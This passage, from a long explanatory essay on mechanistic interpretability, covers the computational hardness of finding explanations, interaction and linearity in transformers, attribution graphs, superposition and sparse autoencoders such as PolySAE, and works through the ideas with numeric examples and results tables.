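Merry and colleagues' conclusion also has a logical gap. They say their test is not a necessary condition, yet in their discussion they call dense networks "not inherently explainable because there is no tractable decomposition for explanation". One of their formal definitions equates inherent explainability with having a complete explanation of their kind, which contradicts their first statement. Even under that definition, they would have to show that no such explanation exists, not just that one is hard to find. For example,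 a dense network could compute parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd), which has a short description.

They admit to using "tractable" loosely and leave its limits to experience. They also suggest starting from one understood part and adding to it step by step, which would avoid searching all the subgraphs. They may well be right about most dense networks, but they would need an argument about difficulty, and computer scientists have a theory for making such arguments.

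### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts problems by how fast the work grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem is easy in this sense if some algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Three harder classes matter here, and the form of the question roughly distinguishes them:

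- **NP** contains questions of the form "is there a …?" for which a proposed answer is quick to check. An example is whether some round trip through 50 cities is shorter than 5,000 kilometres.
- **coNP** contains questions of the form "is it true for every …?" for which a proposed counterexample is quick to check.
- **Σ₂ᵖ** (read "sigma two p") combines the two: "is there a choice that works against every …?" A chess player asks something similar when looking for a move that is good against every reply.

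A problem is hard for a class if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in the class. It is complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has proved that the hardest problems in these classes need more than polynomial time, but nearly all computer scientists believe they do, and the results below rely on that belief.

Most of the theorems concern sufficient explanations. A set of input variables is a sufficient explanation of a prediction if fixing those variables guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other variables take within a stated range. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan when 5a + 3b + 2c is at least 5, and each variable is 0 or 1. For an applicant with a = b = c = 1, the set {a} is sufficient, because a alone contributes 5. The full set of variables is always sufficient, so researchers look for the smallest sufficient set.

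A set of input variables is a sufficient explanation if fixing their values keeps the prediction the same for every setting of the other variables. Deciding whether such a set exists with at most a given number of variables, say ten, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks in general. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) traces the difficulty to two sources. There are exponentially many sets to consider, and checking even one is coNP-complete. Researchers check sets with programs called verifiers, which try to prove that a network's prediction stays the same over a whole range of inputs. In the worst case, the search needs exponentially many verifier queries.

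### What interactions do to the difficulty

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher et al., 2026) tests how much of this difficulty comes from interactions. It studies models that sum the outputs of several small networks, each of which receives only some of the input variables. If every small network receives one variable, the model is additive. If some receive two or three, the model can contain interactions of order two or three, but no higher.

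For additive models, earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the number of verification queries grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. In the loan example, the applicant's score is 10, which is 5 above the threshold. Leaving b free can lower the score by at most 3, and leaving c free can lower it by at most 2. Because these losses add up, an algorithm can compute each one separately, sort them, and free the variables with the smallest losses first until the margin is used up, without checking combinations. Freeing both b and c lowers the score by at most 5, exactly the margin, which leaves {a} as the explanation.

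This no longer holds for models with interactions of bounded order. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for these models, the same level of difficulty as for an unrestricted network. Their proof starts from logical formulas such as "(p and q) or (q and not r)", in which every bracket has at most some fixed number of variables. They build a small network for each bracket that outputs 1 when the bracket is true and 0 otherwise, and the model predicts "yes" if at least one network outputs 1. A method for finding smallest explanations of such models would also solve a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem about formulas. Refaeli and colleagues don't specify which fixed order their theorem covers, so it doesn't establish that interactions between pairs alone make the problem this hard.

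Their three-variable example shows what goes wrong. The model adds one component that depends on x₁ and x₂ to another that depends on x₂ and x₃, and predicts "yes" if the total is at least zero. The input is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. Does fixing x₁ and x₃ at these values guarantee a "yes"?

| | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

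The answer is yes, since the total is 1 either way. But someone who studies the components one at a time finds that each can fall to −2. Adding the two worst cases gives −4, which would mean "no". The two worst cases can't occur together, because one requires x₂ = 0 and the other x₂ = 1. Separate analysis loses this information because the components share a variable.

However, any set of variables that passes the pessimistic calculation does guarantee the prediction. Refaeli and colleagues therefore propose using this calculation despite its pessimism. They call a set strongly sufficient if it guarantees the prediction even when a shared variable can take a different value in each component. Finding the smallest strongly sufficient set takes only a linear number of solver calls, but that set may be larger than the smallest sufficient set. The method gave smaller explanations on average than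 both versions of a simple greedy search on only four of the nine public datasets tested.

When the interactions form small separate groups, the method can avoid this pessimism by merging all components that share a variable, directly or through other components. No two of the resulting groups have a variable in common, so their worst cases can always occur together, and adding them up gives the exact answer. The number of queries becomes linear again, as long as the groups stay below a fixed size. The work within a group is still exponential, because the method has to calculate the worst case for every subset of the group's variables. A group of four has 15 non-empty subsets, so 20 variables in five groups of four require 75 such calculations, compared with over a million subsets for the 20 variables together.

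A set of variables can have few interactions and still fail this condition. In a chain of 100 variables where each interacts only with the next, 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs interact, but merging the variables that interact puts all 100 in one group. The theorem works very well if the variables instead form 50 separate pairs, but it would not help with a chain, though some other method might.

On each of the same nine datasets, models with small separate groups gave smaller explanations on average than greedy search did. Greedy search starts with all the variables and drops each one that the verifier shows is unnecessary, either in a fixed order or starting with those that seem to matter least.

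| Dataset | Separate groups | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 31.3% | 66.3% | 54.8% |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 21.1% | 55.2% | 62.3% |
| Heart Disease | 18.9% | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| California Housing | 15.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |

The percentages are the average share of the input variables that an explanation includes. The gap is large for the two credit datasets and almost disappears for California Housing, which has only eight variables. On German Credit, the fixed-order search took an average of 51 minutes per case, close to the one-hour limit in several of the experiments, so part of its disadvantage may come from searches that ran out of time.

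The guarantees also cover only small changes, with continuous variables moving by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. When Refaeli and colleagues let the variables in the Heart Disease data range over all the values in the training data, the average strongly sufficient explanation grew from 29% of the variables to 61%. An explanation that holds over the full range of inputs, as premise 1 of the argument requires, may therefore have to include most of the variables.

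Higher-order interactions soon made explanations slow to compute. On the Bike Sharing data, which has 12 input variables, Refaeli and colleagues trained models with interactions of order two, three and four, and with groups of up to four, five and six variables. Accuracy rose from 91.6% to 91.8% and then 93.0%. The average time per explanation rose from about four minutes to 15, and at order four only 1,096 of 3,450 cases (31.8%) produced a usable explanation within an hour. A plain search through all subsets solved every case for the two datasets with eight variables, but none of the 200 German Credit cases, which have 20.

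These results support the argument in one respect. For the same type of explanation and model, introducing interactions makes an easy search very hard, and confining them to small groups makes it easy again. But the researchers built these models from separate networks, so they already knew the components. Someone studying an ordinary network has to find them first. Simas says of his own results that a supplied decomposition can make the check efficient, but that discovering and validating one is additional work.

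### Explaining one prediction or all of them

An additive model can still be hard to explain. Bassan and colleagues compared how hard it is to find the smallest local and global explanations. A local explanation is a set of variables that accounts for a single prediction, while a global one determines the prediction for every possible input.

| Model | One prediction | All predictions |
|---|---|---|
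| Linear model | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

For a linear model, the local problem is easy because, as the loan example showed, each variable's weight shows its contribution to a single decision. The global problem requires knowing whether a variable ever matters. In the loan model, c changes the decision only for applicants whose 5a + 3b equals 3 or 4. Such applicants exist, since a = 0 and b = 1 gives 3. If the weight of c were 1 instead of 2, c would matter only when 5a + 3b equals 4, which never happens. With many variables, checking whether one of them matters means finding out whether any selection of the other weights adds up to a number in a narrow range. This is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard, and Bassan and colleagues base their proof on it.

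So a model with no interactions in its score can still be hard to explain globally, because the yes/no decision depends on all the contributions together. This result matters less in practice than it seems to, because subset-sum problems are hard only if the numbers can have many digits. Sixty whole-number weights below 100, for example, have fewer than 6,000 possible totals, which a computer can list almost instantly.

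For neural networks the order reverses, and the global problem is easier. A single prediction can have many smallest explanations. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if at least ten of 20 switches are on, and all 20 are on. Any ten switches are enough to guarantee the answer, but nine are not, so there are 184,756 smallest explanations. The global problem has only one minimal set, which here is all 20 switches, because each of them matters for some input. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global minimal set is unique in general. A search can therefore find it by trying to drop each variable once, in any order, which takes only about n verification queries for a network with n inputs.

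The global answer is also less informative. It lists the inputs that ever matter but not how the network uses them, and for many networks it would list every input. Premise 1 requires much more than such a list.

Uniqueness also depends on allowing every combination of inputs. Simas gives the example of a controller with two hazard sensors, which needs both if all four combinations of readings can occur. If the two readings always match, either sensor is enough, so there are two smallest sets. With inputs restricted in this way, choosing a small enough set becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for systems described by compact circuits. Considering only realistic inputs therefore makes the search harder in this case, although it is a natural way to try to make an explanation easier to find.

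### Searching for circuits inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internals, which sets of input variables do not describe. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses the search for circuits in networks of ordinary neurons without attention layers. It defines a circuit as a subset of the neurons together with the connections between them. A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the network's behaviour when all other neurons are set to zero.

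Checking a circuit on one given input takes a single run, but finding a small circuit is hard. Many versions of the problem are NP-hard and some are Σ₂ᵖ-hard, and limiting the search to shallow networks doesn't remove the difficulty. For many versions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient approximation, such as a fast method that always finds a circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

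The search is hard largely because the circuit has to be the smallest one, which a researcher who wants to understand a network may not need. Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit quasi-minimal if it is sufficient and contains at least one known breaking point, a neuron without which the circuit fails. It may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. To find a quasi-minimal circuit for a given input, a researcher can switch off neurons one after another until the behaviour breaks. The circuit just before the break is sufficient, and the last neuron switched off is the breaking point. This takes at most one run per neuron, however many subsets of neurons there are. However, a quasi-minimal circuit could include nearly the whole network.

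All these hardness results describe the worst case. They show that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks might be easier than the worst ones. Engineers who check computer chips routinely solve logical problems with many thousands of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues defend their approach by saying that too little is known about interpretability problems to make extra assumptions, and that experiments suggest the practical problems are at least this hard. The second reason is weaker, because a method can also fail in experiments for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as unrepresentative data.

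In practice, researchers use shortcuts without guarantees. One widely used method, ACDC, tries removing edges one at a time, so for the network with 336 edges it could finish one pass after 336 tests instead of 2^336. The circuits such methods return may not be the ones researchers were looking for. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), the circuits found by another method, EAP-IG, change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts that define the behaviour.

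## How does linearity let parts be studied one at a time?

The bank's loan score was easy to explain because the contributions of its variables simply add up. Every linear function has this property. It multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products, usually together with a constant term:

f(x₁, …, x₂₀) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

If the 20 inputs are on/off switches, 21 measurements determine the function completely, just as 101 were enough for 100 switches. The measurement with every switch off gives c, and subtracting c from each of the others gives the coefficients. An arbitrary function takes all 2^20 = 1,048,576 measurements, and functions with limited interactions fall in between:

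| Highest interaction order | Measurements for 20 switches |
|---|---|
| No interactions | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 4 | 6,196 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

For on/off inputs, "linear" and "additive" mean the same thing. If each of the 20 inputs instead has ten possible values, an additive function can add a different amount for each value, so determining the function takes 1 + 20 × 9 = 181 measurements, while a linear function still takes only 21.

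The 21 measurements are enough if the function is linear, but they can't show that it is. Suppose someone adds a term that contributes 1 only when all 20 switches are on. The new function isn't linear, but it matches the old one at all but one of the million or so settings, including all 21 that were measured. Researchers therefore have to establish that a function is linear in some other way, usually from its formula. They have the formula of a neural network, so they can look for the parts that are linear.

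Linearity is especially useful in a network with many layers, because consecutive linear steps merge into one. Suppose one layer computes m = x₁ + 2x₂ and n = 3x₁ − x₂, and the next layer outputs 2m + n. Substituting gives 5x₁ + 3x₂, which we can understand without knowing what m and n mean. Premise 5 of the argument (reading a weight requires knowing what the activations on either side of it mean) then causes no trouble, because only the inputs and outputs need interpreting. This explains the exception that Olah allows for transformers without ordinary neurons. He compares this case to a function in a computer program that can be described by its arguments and return value alone.

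### Paths through an attention-only transformer

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, called the embedding, which is the starting value of that token's residual stream. Each attention layer has several heads, which copy information from the streams of earlier tokens and add it to the stream of the current one. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

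Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote small attention-only transformers as sums of separate paths. The idea is easiest to see with ordinary numbers in place of matrices. Let e stand for the embedding, u for the unembedding, and h for what a head does to the stream. A model with one head computes u(1 + h)e, where the 1 stands for the information that passes by the head unchanged. Multiplying out gives ue + uhe. With a second layer containing a head g, the model computes

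u(1 + g)(1 + h)e = ue + uhe + uge + ughe

One path bypasses both heads, two paths go through a single head each, and the last goes through both. Real models have matrices instead of numbers, but the algebra is the same as long as the order of multiplication stays the same. Elhage and colleagues say that each path "can be reasoned about independently", since the model combines the paths only by adding them up. The path that bypasses every head can only use the current token, and it helps with predictions such as "Obama" after "Barack".

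The number of paths still grows exponentially with depth. If each layer has 12 heads, a path can go through one of them or skip the layer, so two layers give 13 × 13 = 169 paths and 12 layers give 13^12, or about 23 trillion. But because the paths' outputs are added together, researchers can test a whole class of paths at once. When Elhage and colleagues removed every path that goes through a head in both layers of a two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse. They expected such paths to matter more in larger models.

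All of this treats h as fixed, but h varies. A head's contribution is the attention it gives to an earlier token multiplied by the content it copies from there, and both depend on the tokens. Suppose the content is either 5 or 0, and the head gives it 80% of its attention if the current token is "in" and 10% otherwise. When the content is 5, the contribution is 0.8 × 5 = 4 if the current token is "in" and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 if it isn't. When the content is 0, the contribution is 0 either way. The interaction between the content and the current token is therefore 4 − 0.5 − 0 + 0 = 3.5, which is most of the total effect of 4.

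Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. The first run records how much attention every head gives to every token. In the second, the heads reuse these patterns whatever the tokens are. If the attention in the example stays at 80%, the content contributes 4 with or without "in", so the interaction is 4 − 4 − 0 + 0 = 0. With the patterns frozen, the model's scores are a linear function of the tokens. A different text produces different patterns and so a different linear function, and researchers have to explain separately why the heads attend where they do.

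Studying these two questions separately let Elhage and colleagues find a fault in their one-layer models. A head in such a model can use "keep" to predict the last word of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It multiplies one number that depends on "keep" and the current word ("in" or "at") by another that depends on "keep" and the next word ("mind" or "bay"). A head that makes both phrases more likely therefore also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues say they often saw such faults when they read the weights.

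With two layers, the most interesting part of the computation can be in the attention patterns. The two-layer models contain induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. An induction head finds the right place only because a head in the first layer has recorded, at each token, which token came before it. Treating the attention patterns as fixed hides this cooperation between heads. Elhage and colleagues recovered it by expanding the attention scores into paths as well, but each term then involves a pair of paths, one from the attending token and one from the token it attends to. They later found that a software bug had hidden some of the cooperation in one diagram, where two induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

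Layers of ordinary neurons, where the expansion stops, hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Freezing a language model on one input

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the freezing method to complete language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a cross-layer transcoder to replace the layers of ordinary neurons by reproducing their outputs. It has up to 30 million features, of which at most a few hundred are active on a typical token. For a chosen prompt, they then added the correction needed to make the replacement match the original exactly. They also froze the attention patterns and the numbers by which the model divides the residual stream to control its size.

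The input to each feature is then exactly a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. An earlier feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight that stays fixed for a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the smaller of the two models they studied correctly continues with "DAG". The graph shows separate routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their initials, and from there to features that promote "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the features for one of these words, the features for its initial also weakened.

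The graph describes the model's response to a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve by a straight line that touches it at one point. For the curve y = x² at x = 3, the line gives 9.6 at x = 3.1, close to the true value of 9.61, but at x = 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. They tested how quickly the frozen model becomes inaccurate by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean identical directions. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects.

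More seriously, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that token because it had followed "Aunt". Similarly, when the model picks 1945 from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the text next to option B but doesn't show how the model recognised the right year. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

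The corrections cause another problem, because they feed into the graph without an explanation of where they come from. Without corrections, the largest transcoder for the smaller model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software in scrambled spelling, almost everything on the scrambled words was correction, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for familiar people suppress a feature for being unable to answer.

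Later work has tried to explain the frozen attention patterns. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains these patterns by interactions between features and adds the interactions to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) works directly on the original model and needs no replacement model. In a single run, it looks for low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another.

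This work brings back the interactions that freezing removed. An attention score depends on products of what the two tokens' streams contain, so its natural parts are pairs of features. With 100 active features at each token, one head's score for a single pair of tokens involves 10,000 feature pairs. Freezing lets researchers study everything else one part at a time, but it doesn't make attention itself any more linear.

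### Storing features as directions and computing with them

The claim that a network stores features as directions is different from the claim that it computes linearly on them, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a layer stores feature a along the direction (1, 0) and feature b along (0, 1). If both have strength 0.6, the layer's activations are 0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0.6), and each coordinate gives the strength of one feature. With superposition, the directions would overlap and each reading would include some of the other feature, but the features would still be directions.

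Now suppose that a neuron in the next layer applies a nonlinear function, ReLU(a + b − 1), to these linearly stored features. With a alone, the input to the ReLU is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so the neuron outputs 0. The same happens with b alone. With both, the input is 0.2 and the neuron outputs 0.2. The interaction is 0.2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.2, so the whole output comes from the interaction. The neuron acts as a soft version of "a and b", and someone who tested the features one at a time would conclude that neither affects its output.

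The reverse can also happen. A network could store the time as a point on a circle, like the tip of an hour hand. No single direction stands for "later", but moving the time forward by three hours rotates the point by 90 degrees, which is a linear operation. So evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the other.

Networks need nonlinear steps even for simple tasks. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a feature that should be active whenever two numbers add up to 5. Suppose its input is g(first number) + h(second number), and it is active when this input is positive. To respond to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it needs g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) to be positive. Adding these and regrouping gives [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)], so at least one of the brackets must be positive. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

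A model therefore needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and a property of their sum. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found features that work like entries in a table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These feed into features for a sum ending in 5. Because the thresholds prevent the steps from merging into one linear function, someone has to work out what the intermediate features mean. The researchers say they mislabelled some of these features when they looked only at text that activated them.

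### Adding products to a sparse autoencoder

Most features that researchers study come from tools built on the assumption that features add up. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a small network trained to represent a layer's activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by that strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations.

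Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026) argue in *PolySAE* that a sum can't represent some combinations of meaning. If "coffee" and "star" are both active, a standard decoder adds their two directions, so it would produce the same result for a text about Starbucks and one about a film star drinking coffee. Giving Starbucks its own feature can avoid this, but then nothing shows how that feature relates to "coffee" and "star". PolySAE keeps the standard encoder, so features are still directions, and adds terms to the decoder for products of two and three features. The product of "coffee" and "star" is zero unless both are active, and it can add a direction that neither feature has alone.

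A set of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, too many for each pair to have its own direction. Koromilas and colleagues therefore build all the pair terms from a small shared set of directions, for example 64. On GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters.

PolySAE was compared with standard autoencoders on four language models, using three methods of enforcing sparsity. One test measured how well the single most informative feature could classify texts, for example by topic or programming language. The scores below are F1 scores, averaged over the three sparsity methods and six datasets. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false alarms and misses.

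| Language model | Standard | PolySAE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The average gain is about 8 points, but it is smallest for the largest model. Four models are too few to tell whether size is the reason. Some of the gain may also come from something other than products. PolySAE requires the shared directions in which it combines features to be perpendicular, and on GPT-2 Small this requirement alone added 2.9 points.

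If activations contained many products of features, a decoder with product terms should reproduce the activations more accurately. PolySAE's error was lower in only three of the 12 comparisons and slightly higher in seven. The differences were small, and 64 shared directions may be too few to capture the products, but this result gives little reason to think that the networks' activations contain many such products.

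Koromilas and colleagues also checked whether PolySAE had merely learned which features tend to appear together. The strength of an interaction was almost uncorrelated with how often its two features were active together (r = 0.06), which suggests that PolySAE had learned something else. For the covariance of a standard autoencoder's features, the correlation was 0.82, but this comparison is less informative because covariance itself measures how features vary together. They also had the language model GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the learned pairs for how well they matched the combined meaning, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 out of 1. Some of these were convincing, but most of the 70,000 had no such clear interpretation.

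In a further experiment, the researchers steered GPT-2 towards combined meanings by changing its activations. Adding PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made it write about the Keystone XL pipeline, while adding a standard autoencoder's directions made it write about a different pipeline. PolySAE did better than the standard autoencoder for 21 of 27 such concepts. The researchers added only the two features' ordinary directions and left out the product term, so the experiment doesn't test the products, though it suggests that PolySAE learns better directions for single features.

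The Starbucks example also shows that whether features interact depends on the choice of features. If "Starbucks" counts as a feature, the decoder can again sum its features. Any function of 20 switches becomes linear if every combination of switches has its own term, but that requires 1,048,575 terms. Removing interactions by introducing new features can therefore leave a linear function with far too many terms to understand.

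### When every coefficient is readable

In Merry and colleagues' regression with 10,000 variables, each coefficient has a clear meaning. It is how much the prediction changes when that variable increases by one and the others stay the same. The rule for combining the contributions is equally clear, since they are added together. But every linear regression follows this rule, so someone who knows it still can't say which kinds of case get a high prediction from this one, or why.

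A list of 20 variables describes the model well if their coefficients are large and the rest are close to zero. But if all 10,000 coefficients are about the same size and the variables vary equally, the top 20 account for only 0.2% of the total. Merry and colleagues suggest grouping the variables, for example into demographics and blood test results, and explaining the groups first. This works only if meaningful groups exist, and they may not if software generated the variables. Even when a score is perfectly additive, questions about its yes/no decisions can be hard to answer, as the subset-sum problem showed.

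The one-layer transformers have the same problem. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the matrix that describes how one head's copying affects the next token has 2.5 billion entries. Reading them at one per second would take almost 80 years. Elhage and colleagues write that there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery" in these models, but they compare this kind of understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression, which are too many for anyone to keep in their head.

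Lipton (2016) concludes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linearity alone does not make a model interpretable. A linear model with enough variables can be less transparent than a compact neural network, if transparency means a person can take in the whole model at once. He also warns that coefficients can be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes variables for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

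To see how this happens, suppose that 1,000 old and 1,000 young people have the following risks of flu:

| | Vaccinated | Unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 14% (800 people) | 20% (200 people) |
| Young | 2% (200 people) | 8% (800 people) |
| Everyone | 11.6% | 10.4% |

Vaccination lowers the risk of flu by six percentage points in both age groups. But most vaccinated people are old, and old people get flu more often, so vaccinated people as a whole have a higher risk than unvaccinated people. A regression that includes age gives vaccination a coefficient of −6 points, while one that leaves age out gives +1.2 points.

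The interaction between vaccination and age is 14 − 2 − 20 + 8 = 0, although there seems to be one because the coefficient of one variable depends on the other. The sign changes because the two variables are correlated in the data. If they interacted, vaccination would lower the risk by different amounts for old and young people, say ten points and two points.

The two kinds of dependence affect different conclusions. In the regression that includes age, switching vaccination on lowers the prediction by six points, whatever the person's age, so we can understand this part of the model's computation on its own. The correlation matters when we explain why training produced this coefficient or use it to draw conclusions about vaccines, because both depend on which other variables the model had.

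Elhage and colleagues point out that the same problem affects attention heads. A head may give a token zero weight because another head already attends to that token and does the same job. The zero correctly shows that this head does not attend to the token, but the model as a whole may still rely on it.

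## How does sparsity keep the interactions few?

Where a network isn't linear, researchers hope that sparsity leaves few enough interactions to examine. They use "sparsity" for three properties. Connection sparsity means that most weights between components are zero. Activation sparsity means that few components are active on any one input. Interaction sparsity means that few of the possible interactions differ noticeably from zero. The number of measurements needed to describe a function depends on its interactions, but researchers mostly work with the other two properties because they are easier to impose and measure.

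### Three properties that can occur separately

Each of these examples has one kind of sparsity and lacks the other two:

| Example | Connections | Activations | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 switches, computed by a tree of two-input gates | Sparse | Dense | Dense |
| A linear layer in which every input is on and feeds every output | Dense | Dense | None |
| The square of the sum of 10,000 features, 20 of them on | Dense | Sparse | Dense |

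The parity tree needs only 19 gates with 38 incoming connections, and each gate is on for half of all inputs. Yet every group of two or more switches has a nonzero interaction, for a total of 1,048,555 interactions. In the last example, any two features of strength 1 have an interaction of (1 + 1)² − 1² − 1² + 0 = 2, no matter how rarely they are on together.

Whether connections are sparse also depends on the choice of components. A member of the OpenAI team whose sparse models appear below makes this point in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. If the features are the neurons and the individual coordinates of the residual stream, setting most weights to zero leaves most features unconnected to each other. If a feature is instead a direction across hundreds of neurons, it can connect to almost every other feature even though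 each neuron has only a few connections.

### Pairs on one input and pairs in the whole network

Suppose a layer has 10,000 features. They form 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs, too many for anyone to examine. If only 20 features are active on some input, they form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The other pairs can be ignored for that input, because the interaction formula gives zero whenever one of the two features is off. The number of triples falls from about 167 billion to 1,140. But if any number of features can interact, even 20 active features form more than a million groups.

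The next input activates a different set of features, and there are about 4 × 10^61 possible sets of 20. Explaining one input covers 190 pairs of features, so covering every pair once takes at least 263,132 inputs. If features were active at random, any two would be active together about four times in a million inputs, and nearly every pair would occur within a few million. A full account of the network could therefore still need fifty million entries, even though the explanation of each input would be short.

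Real features aren't active at random, so many pairs may never be active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, recall that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features were never active at the same time. Someone who only wants to explain how the network handles ordinary text can ignore such pairs. But Premise 1 also covers untested inputs, and an unusual one might activate both features at once.

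### Why rare features can share dimensions

Activation sparsity also affects how a network stores its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. They used synthetic data so they could choose how often each feature was active. When features were active all the time, the network kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. When features were rare, it stored more of them than it had dimensions, which is called superposition.

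The simplest case has two features, a and b, and a single number to store them in. The network can store a − b. To recover a, it applies a ReLU to the stored number, and to recover b, it applies a ReLU to the same number with its sign reversed:

| a | b | Stored number | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

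This works perfectly unless both features are active. If each is active half the time, independently of the other, both are active on a quarter of inputs. If each is active 5% of the time, both are active on only one input in 400, so the network can represent a second feature with only rare errors. Without the ReLU, adding the second feature is never worthwhile, because a linear network can't filter out the unwanted signal.

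With five features and two dimensions, the directions can form a regular pentagon. A feature of strength 1 then also registers as 0.31 on its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the other two. Elhage and colleagues use the term interference for this effect, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a small negative constant added before the ReLU can remove the positive ones. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

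Interference is not always an interaction, since a reading of a + 0.31b contains interference from b but is still additive. The ReLU can turn interference into an interaction, as in the last row of the table, where the interaction between a and b in the recovered value of a is 0.3 − 0.8 − 0 + 0 = −0.5. The two features may be unrelated and interact only because they share a dimension. Activation sparsity makes each such interaction occur rarely, but it also leads the network to create more of them, because sparse features can share dimensions with little error.

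In larger toy networks, features often split into small groups, such as pairs, triangles or pentagons, with each group perpendicular to the others. A feature then interferes only with the few others in its group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to their toy networks.

Decomposability lets people think about one feature at a time, but it isn't enough on its own to understand a network. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers also have to find the features, which for linear representations means finding their directions. Under superposition, each feature still has its own direction, so the network can still be decomposable. But the directions no longer line up with neurons, which makes them harder to find.

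Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks are noisy versions of much larger, very sparse ones. If so, sparse structure exists and researchers only have to recover it. The toy experiments show that training can produce superposition when sparse features exist. They can't establish that real networks are like this, because the experimenters put the sparse features into the data.

### Connections that superposition leaves behind

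Turner and colleagues tested how sparse an ordinary network becomes when rewritten in terms of features. They trained a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to replace its neurons with 4,096 features. Then they calculated a separate weight for every possible connection between the tokens, positions, features and next-token scores. In the original model, these connections share parameters because they pass through a residual stream with only 256 dimensions. Written out separately, they number about 331 million, more than a hundred times the model's parameter count.

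Some of these connections are interference. The largest weight on the direct route from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, and it presumably exists because the tokens have to share the 256 dimensions. Someone who read the weights in order of size would therefore start with a connection that does nothing useful.

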